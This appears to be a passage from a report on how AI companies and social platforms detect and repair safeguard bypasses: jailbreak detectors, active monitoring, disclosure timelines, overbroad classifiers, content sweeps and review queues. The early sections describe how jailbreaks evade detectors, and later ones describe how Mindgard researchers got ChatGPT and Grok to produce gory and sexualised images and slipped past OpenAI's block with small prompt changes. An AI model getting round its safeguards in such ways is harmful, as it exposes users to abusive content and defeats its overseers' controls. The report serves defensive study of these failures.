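Self-labelling fails when a jailbreak is unlike anything in the detector's training data. The detector gives the prompt a low score and labels it ordinary. The prompt is then added to the training data as an example of permitted content, so retraining trains the next detector to let it through. A person could correct the label, but the method is designed to work without human review.

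Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two automated attack methods absent from their dataset. Of the attack prompts that got harmful answers, the detector caught 14% from one method and 10% from the other.

Other unseen attacks are much easier to catch. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a classifier on all but one type of jailbreak, tested it on the type left out, and repeated this for five types. The classifier missed no jailbreaks from two types, 4% from two others, and 8% of those that gave the chatbot a moral argument for breaking its rules. When trained on every type, it missed 1.7%.

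These results are probably too optimistic. Software had sorted most of the jailbreaks into types with only a little over 80% accuracy, so some examples of the "missing" type probably stayed in the training data. People had also written all the jailbreaks in ordinary English. A company that reports how well its classifier handles unseen attacks should therefore explain how different those attacks were from the training data.

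To catch more unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, which tests how a prompt affects a chatbot. It first checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful and ignores the prompt if it wasn't. A language model then separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, one at a time, each concerning a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. It sends each resulting prompt to a small chatbot.

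If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system classifies the text as a jailbreak. Counting types works better than counting harmful answers, because a chatbot sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one again. That could produce ten harmful answers, all of the same type.

Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful prompts from one automated method and 51% from the other, about five times as many as the detector. It was less accurate than the detector on the main dataset. When each system wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that got harmful answers, while the detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks.

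The detector and active monitoring are therefore most useful together. The detector can block familiar jailbreaks before the chatbot answers, and monitoring can show analysts new ones to add to the training data. Monitoring would have found about three-quarters of the jailbreaks that the detector missed and that got harmful answers. But it works only after an attack has succeeded, so it can shorten the exposure window but can't protect against the first use. At a 1% false positive rate, analysts would also have to read about 10,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

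Engineers at a social platform could similarly take the disguise from a reported post, apply it to forbidden posts that the classifier reliably catches, and see whether the scores fall. If they do, the disguise is a bypass, and the engineers can use the altered posts as examples for retraining.

### The Mindgard report

The experiments suggest that one example can be enough to start a good repair. A 2026 case shows how much can go wrong before and after the repair starts.

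Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, slightly changed a prompt already circulating widely. ChatGPT produced gory and sexualised images in response to the new version, which contained no request for them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May and got an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers got past the block with minor changes.

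OpenAI said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt" after the BBC contacted it, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), published on 18 June. Mindgard said further small changes still produced disturbing images.

Mindgard sent its report between two and a half and seven weeks before the June coverage, depending on the day in May. Engineers probably didn't need all of that time to build a block. The automated reply suggests that some of it passed before the right person read the report. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for reporting bypasses. Anthropic has since opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, which companies use to receive reports of security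 flaws.

Researchers can also add to the delay. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) gives the dates for an earlier bypass that produced sexualised images of real and invented people. Mindgard discovered it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. Mindgard therefore took 27 days to report the bypass, and OpenAI had 22 days to respond before publication.

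OpenAI described its June fix as a safeguard against a type of prompt, which suggests the fix may have a weakness. The prompts were innocently worded, so a classifier that reads prompts had little to detect. But the images were plainly forbidden, and a classifier that checks finished images doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. In 2025, OpenAI said that Safety Reasoner checked generated images and blocked unsafe ones in real time. Either that check did not cover these images or it failed to recognise them, and in both cases fixing the image check would be the more durable repair.

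Mindgard's later successes prove that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have made the attack work less often. For example, if the new safeguards had cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2%, Mindgard could still have produced another image by trying repeatedly. Neither company seems to have published success rates from before and after the repair. Both have a commercial interest in how people see the incident, since Mindgard sells security testing and OpenAI sells ChatGPT.

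In July, Mindgard showed that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the researchers recorded a successful demonstration, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

OpenAI's fix could not protect Grok's users, and the publicity may have helped people try the technique elsewhere. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, proposes that US agencies collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, and test them on models across the industry. If such a process had existed in May, SpaceXAI might have learned about the technique weeks before Axios called.

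### Blocking too much

The fastest way to block a bypass is to switch off the whole product, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to CNAS, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model when Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported bypass and disable access. Anthropic then withdrew the model from the public entirely, and it was still unavailable on 26 June. The withdrawal stopped anyone from using the bypass but also cut off legitimate users.

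Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that the classifiers aren't meant to block.

The extra mistakes come partly from what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The classifier blocks any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some harmless ones. A wider margin makes a bypass harder, because an attacker has to make a dangerous request look completely innocent. But it causes particular trouble in programming, where an honest developer and an attacker may both ask a chatbot to find the flaw in a piece of code.

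Haste was one cause. Anthropic had less than three weeks to produce the new classifier, with its product offline and the government waiting. That left little time to collect examples of harmless requests that resemble the attack, which a classifier needs to tell the two apart. Anthropic had also deliberately made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and CNAS notes that the company expected some harmless requests to trigger the safeguards even at launch.

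An Anthropic spokesperson described the same trade-off in June, when users complained about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restrict its use in developing advanced AI. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's later work on Fable 5's biology classifier illustrates a more careful repair. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally block harmful biology requests and research that could be misused. The retrained classifier blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than the one Fable 5 launched with.

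An operator can't always wait for all of this while people are using a bypass, but it can limit the damage from an emergency fix. Before switching on a new rule, engineers can run it on recent content that reviewers have already judged permitted. If it matches none of 100,000 randomly chosen permitted posts, the 3/n bound puts its false positive rate at no more than about 3 in 100,000. On the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day, that could still mean 300 wrong flags daily, so sending matched posts to a reviewer may be better than deleting them.

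Emergency rules should also expire unless somebody renews them. Users blocked by mistake usually can't tell which rule blocked them, so their complaints may never reach the engineer who wrote it. With an expiry date, that engineer has to check after a week or two whether the retrained classifier has made the rule unnecessary.

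## Searching out posts that already got through

Blocking a bypass doesn't remove the posts that went up while it worked, so the platform still has to find them. Software searches published content for likely cases, and people check the results.

AI companies can search stored conversations in a similar way. They can't take back the answers, so the search mainly shows them which accounts used the bypass and what they got from it. On a social platform, a search can still prevent harm, though less with each passing day.

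### The steps of a sweep

Suppose fraudsters advertise a fake investment scheme in posts that use a coded phrase and a few stock pictures, and a user reports one. An analyst first collects confirmed examples and works out what they share, such as the phrase, the pictures or a linked website. It also helps to collect permitted posts that look similar, such as warnings about the fraud, because a search for the phrase will find those too.

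Software then retrieves candidates, which are posts that might fit the description. The simplest method is exact matching, which finds posts with the same phrase, link or file. For files, the software compares cryptographic hashes, which match only if the files are identical. Saving a picture in a different format therefore avoids a match. Perceptual hashes encode how a picture or video looks, and they stay similar when someone crops or compresses it. The platform decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting finds more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

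Neither kind of hash can find a new picture with the same sales pitch, but a platform can search for posts with similar meaning. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at TikTok. A model converts each video into a list of numbers called an embedding. The engineers trained it on 430 million videos, over half with detailed labels, so that videos that break a rule in the same way get similar numbers even if they look different. The system then finds the videos whose embeddings are closest to those of known examples, or "seeds". In tests on 25 trends, about 84% of the top 200 results belonged to the right trend.

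Those tests used a random 5% of each trend's videos as seeds. An analyst starting a sweep has only the posts that users reported, which may be more alike than the rest. Repeating the search with newly confirmed posts as seeds should find some of the variants the first search missed.

The team then ranks the candidates so that reviewers see the most important ones first. The ranking can use a classifier's scores, but views matter too. A post that 50,000 people will see this week should come before one that nobody has opened in a year, even if the classifier is less sure about the first post. *UNIVID* (2026), which describes a video moderation system, weights the violations that the system misses by how many views they get.

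Reviewers read the candidates and decide which ones break the rule. The platform removes those posts, along with any reposts and the stored files, and adds the files' hashes to its database so that nobody can upload the same files again. It should also tell the users, who may want to appeal. The team then samples the remaining posts to estimate how much the sweep missed.

### A sweep with 600,000 candidates

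Suppose the search retrieves 600,000 candidates, of which 5% break the rule. Reading them all at one minute each takes 10,000 hours, or 12.5 working days for 100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If the ranking puts 80% of the violating posts in the top 100,000, the reviewers can read those 100,000 posts in about two days.

| | Candidates | Violating posts | Days for 100 reviewers | Minutes of review per violating post |
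|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 100,000 | 24,000 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Everything else | 500,000 | 6,000 | 10.4 | 83 |
| Total | 600,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 | 20 |

After the second day, finding each violating post takes about 20 times as much work. Before deciding whether to continue, the team can read a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining 500,000 posts. This would take under 17 hours of work, or ten minutes if split among all 100 reviewers. The sample should contain about 12 violating posts, which would suggest that between 3,000 and 10,000 are left.

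That estimate covers only the candidates. Suppose another 10,000 posts used the bypass in a form that the search didn't match, so nobody ranks or reads them. After 12.5 days, the team would have found every violating post on its list, but only 75% of those on the platform. If it stopped after two days, it would have found 60%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that reviewing posts inside the candidate list, no matter how many, cannot establish an upper limit on how many posts the search missed. To guarantee a limit, the team has to sample posts outside the list. The number it must check is proportional to the total number of posts outside the list divided by the number of misses it wants to rule out.

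If the platform has a billion other posts, the 3/n bound says it would have to check 300,000 random ones and find no violations to be 95% confident that fewer than 10,000 used the bypass. That would take 5,000 hours, half as long as reading every candidate. Lowering the limit to 1,000 posts would raise the time to 50,000 hours.

Searching takes much less work when reviewers look where misses are most likely, for example among other posts from the same accounts. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) advises platforms that use hash matching to review some of the content it did not detect. It mentions user reports, complaints and stratified sampling (sampling separately from different groups of content) as ways to find such content. User reports can reveal that a search missed something, but not how much more it missed.

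Another option is to run an improved classifier over the whole archive, which has become affordable. The *UNIVID* system costs about $180 per million videos, so a billion would cost about $180,000. Reviewing the results costs more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of a billion permitted videos, the same 100 reviewers would need 104 working days to review the five million false positives.

### Deletions on Weibo

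Some of the most detailed public evidence about sweeps comes from political censorship. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) studied Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site that deletes posts to comply with government requirements. They chose some 3,500 users whose posts the site often deleted and checked their accounts once a minute for about seven weeks in the summer of 2012, collecting 2.38 million posts. They could exclude posts that users had deleted themselves, because one error message seemed to appear only when the site had removed a post.

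Almost 30% of the site's deletions came within 30 minutes of posting and about 90% within a day, but some came more than a month later. Zhu and colleagues doubted that keyword filters and close monitoring of particular users could explain these late deletions, and found signs that the site was also searching through old posts.

On 27 July 2012, 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people" disappeared between 3:25 and 3:30 a.m. The phrase apparently referred to deaths in the Beijing rainstorms that month. The posts were two to five days old, came from different users and shared no picture or original post, so a search for the phrase is the only plausible explanation. Reposts of the same post also tended to disappear together. For over 82% of reposted posts, the deletion times of the copies had a standard deviation of less than five minutes.

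The easiest sweeps look for a phrase or for reposts of an original, because a database can list every match and nobody has to guess which posts might be related. Deleting every match is fast, but it also removes posts that quote the phrase for some other reason. A censor may not mind that, but a platform that wants to keep permitted posts up still needs reviewers.

Noticing what to search for could take much longer. For each day's leading topic among the deleted posts, Zhu and colleagues measured the time from the first post in their data to the start of heavy deletion. This time was under eight hours for half of the 24 topics they could time, but 22 days for one.

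They also estimated how many people it would take to check new posts without software. Users published about 70,000 posts a minute. If an efficient worker could read 50 posts a minute, the site would need 1,400 people reading at once, or 4,200 people to cover a day in three eight-hour shifts. Zhu and colleagues concluded that Weibo must be using a lot of automation. Fifty posts a minute is very fast, even for posts of at most 140 characters. At one minute per post, as in the worked sweep, the site would need 70,000 people reading at once.

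The deletion times can't show how thorough the censors were, because a post that stayed up may have been either missed or permitted. The researchers could also see only each user's latest 50 posts, so they probably undercounted late deletions. Similar figures from companies can't show thoroughness either. According to IT-Online, TikTok removed 93.4% of flagged content within 24 hours of posting in late 2025, but that percentage excludes content that nobody flagged.

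### Copies of the Christchurch video

After the 2019 Christchurch attack, Facebook had to find copies of a single video. The original got about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and by then at least one user had copied it. In the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked over 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had already been posted, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019).

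Facebook had hashed the original so that its systems could recognise visually similar copies, but people kept producing versions that didn't match. Some edited the video to avoid detection. Others filmed a television or recorded their own screens, and websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Rosen reports that Facebook found over 800 visually distinct variants. To catch more of them, engineers added audio matching, which can recognise a soundtrack even when the picture has changed too much for visual matching. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) describes how the company also shared the variants with other companies through a common database.

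Facebook banned every copy of the video, including excerpts in news reports and posts that shared it to raise awareness, so reviewers didn't have to judge why somebody had posted it. In most sweeps reviewers do have to judge that, and one minute per post may be too little time.

Facebook later said it had removed a total of 4.5 million items related to the attack, but copies of the video were still on the site a year afterwards, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. The number of removals shows how much work a platform has done, but calculating recall also requires an estimate of how many copies are left.

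### Sweeps since 2025

No platform seems to have published a full account of a sweep in 2025 or 2026, including the number of candidates, the number of violations found and an estimate of the violations missed. TikTok has published the best evidence on retrieval. Liang and colleagues tested their similarity search on three live trends with a total of 486 videos. It found 96–100% of the videos in each trend, while the ordinary classifier found 1–2%. The team could respond to a new trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier took five days on average.

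However, the search compared the seeds only with newly published videos. The same comparison would work on an archive if the platform has stored the embeddings of its old videos or has the resources to compute them. The researchers also don't explain how they counted the videos in each trend. If they counted only videos that one of the two methods had found, the true recall was lower.

Digital Services Act records offer indirect evidence of whether platforms search older posts. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) compares when content was posted and removed around an election. YouTube, Instagram and Snapchat acted mainly on recent content, while Facebook and TikTok spread their removals more evenly across recent and older content. Regular sweeps would produce the pattern at Facebook and TikTok, but so would user reports of old posts. The records also aren't always reliable. X reported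 a delay of exactly zero, and *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) excludes X from its analysis because the platform's data looked suspicious.

Images can stay up after a platform restricts the feature used to make them. Users of X had been making sexualised images of real people with Grok. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had identified 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible in posts, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

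Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group also found images still accessible through direct links after the posts containing them were gone. A sweep therefore has to delete the stored file as well as the post. The count doesn't show whether X ran a sweep. X could have removed the other 72 images after a search or user reports, or the people who posted them could have deleted them. X may also have removed more images after the count.

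US law now requires small sweeps for intimate images shared without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer regulator that enforces the rule. Because the rule covers only identical copies, it can miss many altered ones, as the 800 variants of the Christchurch video suggest.

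Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), many platforms should use perceptual hashes where they can and check the public images and videos already on their service "within a reasonable time" of introducing the technology. If nobody has verified that a hash comes from an abusive image, the platform should review its first match before treating the hash as reliable. But the draft doesn't specify whether a platform should search its old content again each time it adds a new hash. Without a new search, copies posted before the platform knew about an image could stay up.

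### When lawyers stop searching

Lawyers have worked on a similar problem for about two decades. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search a huge collection of emails and files for everything relevant, and reading it all would cost too much. Many legal teams therefore use active learning. Reviewers label a batch of documents, a model learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the reviewers use the ranking to choose their next batch.

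*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested this approach on 115,737 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and 61,232 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm labelled for cyberbullying. Active learning cut the cost of finding 80% of the forbidden posts by 20% to 55%, compared with training the model on randomly chosen posts.

When attacks were fairly common, at about 13% of comments, having reviewers label the posts with the least certain scores worked better than having them label the highest-scoring posts, which were too similar to improve the model much. For rarer categories, the two methods performed about equally well. In some of these categories, extra training eventually saved less work than it required, shortly before the reviewers reached 80% recall.

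Yang and colleagues already had labels for every post, so they knew when they had reached 80%. A real team has to decide when to stop without knowing this. It can stop when new batches contain few violating posts, but this doesn't guarantee that it has reached its target. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a team that needs a statistical guarantee should use a random sample, though this is impractical in many settings.

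In a sweep, one group of reviewers labels a random sample of candidates before the main review and keeps the violating posts as a test set. The main reviewers don't know which posts are in it. The share of test posts they have reached estimates their recall.

Legal teams often stop as soon as this recall estimate reaches their target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that true recall then tends to fall short, because a team that keeps checking will stop at the first estimate that is high by luck. For example, with ten test documents and a target of 50%, average true recall in a large collection would be about 45%.

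They recommend deciding in advance how many test documents the reviewers must reach. With 14 randomly chosen test documents and a true recall of only 80%, the chance that the reviewers have already reached all 14 is 0.8^14, or about 4.4%. A team that continues until it has reached all 14 can therefore be 95% confident that its recall is at least 80%. With a larger test set, it can stop while a few test documents are still unread.

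| Violating posts in the test set | Number the reviewers must reach | Posts to label if 5% violate | Posts to label if 0.1% violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 280 | 14,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 600 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 3,160 | 158,000 |

A test set of 14 documents takes little work to assemble, but a single document that the model ranks very low can force the team to read almost everything. In one experiment by Lewis and colleagues, the largest of 100 reviews with 14 test documents took 14 times as much work as the largest with 30. In the worked sweep, labelling 1,000 of the 600,000 candidates would produce about 50 test posts and take 17 hours, which is little compared with the 10,000 hours the whole review could take.

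Some legal teams instead pause when they think they have finished, sample the unread documents, and resume only if the sample contains something relevant. Repeating this test makes it unreliable, because a team with a 5% chance of passing wrongly each time would have a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries.

### When reviewers disagree

All these estimates depend on someone's judgement of which documents are relevant. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert had independently judged a random 1,000 of them. The ordinary reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted.

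The review found 64% of the documents that the expert judged relevant, even though the software had passed 97% of them to the reviewers. Most of the losses therefore happened during the human review, not the software search. Skipping the human review would not have been a good solution, because the software had selected about three-quarters of the whole collection.

If moderators rejected the same share of violating posts, two days of work in the example sweep would remove about 16,000 posts instead of 24,000. Moderators would probably do better with copies of a known video and could do worse with coded language. Before a sweep starts, it helps to have several reviewers judge the same few hundred candidates. If they often disagree, clearer instructions may improve recall more than several extra days of reading.

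### How far the legal methods carry over

Moderators can use active learning and test sets much as lawyers do, and they should also choose their stopping rule before they see the results. The 80% target is harder to justify for moderation. A litigant required to hand over 80% of the relevant documents may prefer not to hand over 90%, but a platform has no such reason to avoid finding more. Missing a fifth of the posts may be acceptable for mild insults but not for child abuse images.

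Recall also counts every post equally. If the 6,000 violating posts left after two days of the sweep in the worked example account for only 1% of the views, the team has already dealt with most of the exposure, unless one of those posts is about to go viral. A platform should therefore estimate recall by expected views as well as by number of posts.

The rarity of relevant documents is a bigger obstacle. Lewis and colleagues describe collections with 1% to 3% relevant documents as typical or even low for legal work. Hateful tweets were several times rarer than that, and posts that used any one bypass would be rarer still. In a test category where 0.24% of documents were relevant, reviewers had to read about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one they added to the test set. A platform can review enough posts to get this kind of guarantee for a list of candidates, where violations are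 fairly common, but rarely for its whole archive. Lawyers usually work with a fixed collection, but posts keep arriving during a sweep, so any recall figure has to refer to posts published before a stated date.

In the legal reviews that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse, no later stage can recover an item that the initial search misses. Platforms have an advantage over lawyers because a post that a sweep misses is still public, and a user may report it later. If the platform has kept its description of the pattern, the analyst can add the reported post as a new seed and run the search again.

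## Why human review falls behind new posts

A sweep covers a fixed set of old posts, so a team with enough time can finish it. New posts keep arriving, and the backlog grows whenever they arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. A bypass that adds only a few percent to the work can cause reviewers who were keeping up to fall behind.

### A queue with 16 reviewers

Suppose a platform has 16 reviewers working at any hour, and each handles 60 items an hour. Together they can review 960 items an hour, so they keep up if 900 arrive.

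When a bypass starts to spread, some of the posts that use it reach reviewers because users report them or because engineers have written an emergency rule to send matching posts to review. If this increases the flow by 10%, from 900 to 990 items an hour, and reviewers can clear 960, the backlog grows by 30 items an hour, or 720 a day.

| Time since the bypass began | Items waiting | Wait for a new item | Time to clear the backlog afterwards |
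|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 720 | 45 minutes | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 5,040 | 5¼ hours | 3½ days |
| 30 days | 21,600 | 22½ hours | 15 days |

The last column is based on the assumption that arrivals fall back to 900 an hour once engineers block the bypass. Reviewers then reduce the backlog by only 60 items an hour, so clearing it takes half as long as the bypass lasted. Everything else in the queue waits too, including reports unrelated to the bypass.

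Waits can become long even when reviewers have enough capacity on average, because items arrive unevenly. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test staffing changes before making them. In one example, reviewers in Texas had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Giving them another queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and the average wait from about 3 minutes to 22.

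In simple queueing models, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity, which here had fallen from 59 hours to 7. The 4% of the day that reviewers are idle keeps the wait short, so a manager who cuts staff to reduce that idle time would make the wait longer.

### What to review, and in what order

When reviewers can't read every post, software has to decide which ones they see. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) divides the problem into three decisions: whether a new post stays up for now, whether it joins the review queue, and which waiting post the next free reviewer sees.

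Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to select posts with middling classifier scores for human review. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes reviewers' time because the thresholds don't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do and don't change when the queue gets longer.

For example, suppose a classifier gives a mild insult a 50% chance of breaking the rules and an investment advert a 10% chance of being a fraud. The insult would do 1 unit of harm if it broke the rules, and a fraud would do 10. Removing a permitted post of either kind does 2 units of harm. Without a review, it is better to leave both up, with an expected harm of 0.5 units from the insult and 1 unit from the advert. Reviewing the advert therefore prevents twice as much expected harm as reviewing the insult, although the classifier is much less sure about the insult.

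Under their rule, a post joins the review queue only if the total loss a review would prevent while the post circulates outweighs the delay to other posts. The algorithm estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. As posts using a bypass fill the queue, a new post needs a larger preventable loss to be admitted, and more posts keep the classifier's decision.

Lykouris and Weng compare the results with an ideal system that has the same number of reviewers and no delays. If posts circulate four times as long, the loss above that ideal can quadruple when software or people work alone, but the guaranteed limit on this excess loss only doubles under Lykouris and Weng's rule. The proof makes the generous assumption that reviewers never make mistakes.

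Reviewers' decisions also become training data. If nobody reviews a certain kind of post because the classifier labels it harmless, nothing corrects the classifier's mistakes. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve one place in the queue for a post that the system has too little data to classify, and reviewers take that post first. This should help with unfamiliar posts, but probably not with a bypass that makes a forbidden post look like a familiar, harmless one, because the system would have plenty of data on similar-looking posts and would wrongly classify it as harmless.

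Facebook's simulator was also used to compare ways of ordering the queue. One formula multiplies a post's predicted views by a boost for sensitive topics such as health, so that reviewers see fast-spreading posts early. Another adds points for waiting time, since a low-priority post might otherwise never reach the front.

The same problem affects whole categories. Makhijani and colleagues compared a strict ranking of three categories with a 60:40 split that reserved some time for the lowest-value category. The strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better with more reviewers. A platform short of reviewers will therefore tend to neglect its less serious categories, where a bypass for mild abuse could last a long time.

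### What a delay costs

The harm from a delay depends on how quickly posts spread. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) model harmful posts as spreading somewhat like an infection. Each post directly prompts an average of n* further harmful posts, and those prompt others. If n* is 0.75, one post eventually leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including itself.

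Removing each post after a delay Δ lowers the number of posts it directly prompts from n* to n*_Δ. The share of harmful posts prevented is (n* − n*_Δ)/(1 − n*_Δ). Calculating n*_Δ requires knowing how quickly responses arrive. The researchers model this with a power law, in which activity falls steeply at first and then more slowly. They summarise the speed by the half-life, the time a post takes to prompt half of its direct responses.

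Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 under two hashtags that often attract harmful content. The 24-hour results below are theirs, and the other two rows follow from their equations.

| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Direct responses per post (n*) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Prevented by removal after 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
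| Prevented by removal after 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| Prevented by removal after 24 hours | 29% | 13% |

Even instant removal would prevent only 75% and 44% of the total, because the total includes the original post. Removal after a day still helps because responses taper off slowly. About 14% of the direct responses to a #climatescam post arrive after the first day, and each could start its own chain.

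Speed matters most for posts that spread widely, so Schneider and Rizoiu suggest concentrating on those with n* above 0.8. It also matters more on platforms where posts have short half-lives. They cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram, 24 hours on LinkedIn, 8.8 days on YouTube and nearly four months on Pinterest. With a one-day backlog, reviewers would reach a tweet after most of the activity around it had passed, but they would reach a YouTube video with most of its activity still to come.

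In the queue example, new items wait 5¼ hours for review once the bypass is a week old. Removing posts like those under #climatescam after that long prevents about 37% of the harm, compared with 58% after ten minutes. The 10% increase in reviewers' work has therefore reduced the benefit of removing such posts by over a third, whether or not they used the bypass.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of late removal. The model assumes that the platform finds every harmful response and removes it after the same delay. It also implies that about 8% of direct responses to a #climatescam post arrive more than a week later. Interest seems to fade faster on Facebook. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found that posts around the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. When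 Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, the removals disrupted less than 1% of predicted future engagement.

Legal deadlines for removing posts can make decisions worse. Truong and colleagues warn that tight deadlines leave reviewers less time to judge whether a post is illegal. A platform can also meet a deadline by letting software remove more posts without review, which increases wrongful removals.

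Strict automatic moderation during a surge can also do lasting damage to ordinary activity. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates a platform hit by a sudden wave of harmful posts. Most of the strategies it tests suppressed the wave but sharply reduced ordinary activity, which largely failed to recover. The best strategy was a controller that, somewhat like a thermostat, continually adjusted to the gap between the platform's current state and a target. It allowed slightly more harm but preserved much more ordinary activity. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that platforms should plan how to relax emergency measures before introducing them.

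### What more staff cannot fix

In the example, adding one reviewer to every shift would raise capacity to 1,020 items an hour, enough to handle the 990 that arrive. Hiring costs little and is a good solution for a simple backlog, although new reviewers need training and the bypass may be gone by the time they start. Other problems remain no matter how many people a platform hires.

Review can also fall behind when few reviewers read the language of the new posts. Suppose only 2 of the 16 reviewers read a certain language, in which 100 of the 900 hourly items normally arrive. Together they can clear 120 an hour. If the bypass spreads only in that language and adds 90 items an hour, their backlog grows by 70 an hour, while the other 14 reviewers have time to spare. Hiring ten more people who don't read the language would not shorten the wait. Makhijani and colleagues describe Facebook's system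 passing items from queue to queue when no available reviewer has the right skills.

Slang causes a less visible problem. Reviewers know to pass on a post they can't read, but they will approve one that seems clear if they don't know its coded meaning. The decision takes seconds and looks like good work in the productivity figures. The post may also enter the training data as an example of permitted content, and the classifier then learns to allow similar posts.

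Reviewers also disagree about posts they understand. Facebook has developed a statistical system that combines several reviewers' decisions on the same item and weights each decision by the reviewer's reliability. In a simple version, two people judge each post and a third breaks ties. If each is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right about 94% of the time.

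This takes an average of 2.26 reviews per item. The example team has 60 spare reviews an hour, so it could do this for only about 48 of its 900 hourly items. It would also do little to correct errors on coded language, because reviewers who have never met a term will all make the same mistake.

If fatigue slows the 16 reviewers from 60 items an hour each to 56, they can clear only 896 an hour instead of 960, and a queue that was stable starts to grow even without a bypass. Overtime is a risky remedy because tired reviewers are likely to slow down further or make more mistakes.

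The content can harm reviewers. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a 2025 report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes human review as often psychologically harmful, as well as costly and hard to scale. A surge in posts makes the harm worse if the same few specialists have to review hundreds of versions of one disturbing image. Platforms can blur or rewrite some material before reviewers see it, and *HateBuffer* (2025) explores modifying hate speech to protect moderators' wellbeing. But a modified post may lose the detail that shows it breaks a rule, so reviewers need a way to see the original.

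People tend to find a false claim more believable after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) found that prompting moderators to think about accuracy protected them. This is an easy safeguard for reviewers of misinformation, who may see one claim dozens of times in a shift.

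### Reviewer numbers and workloads

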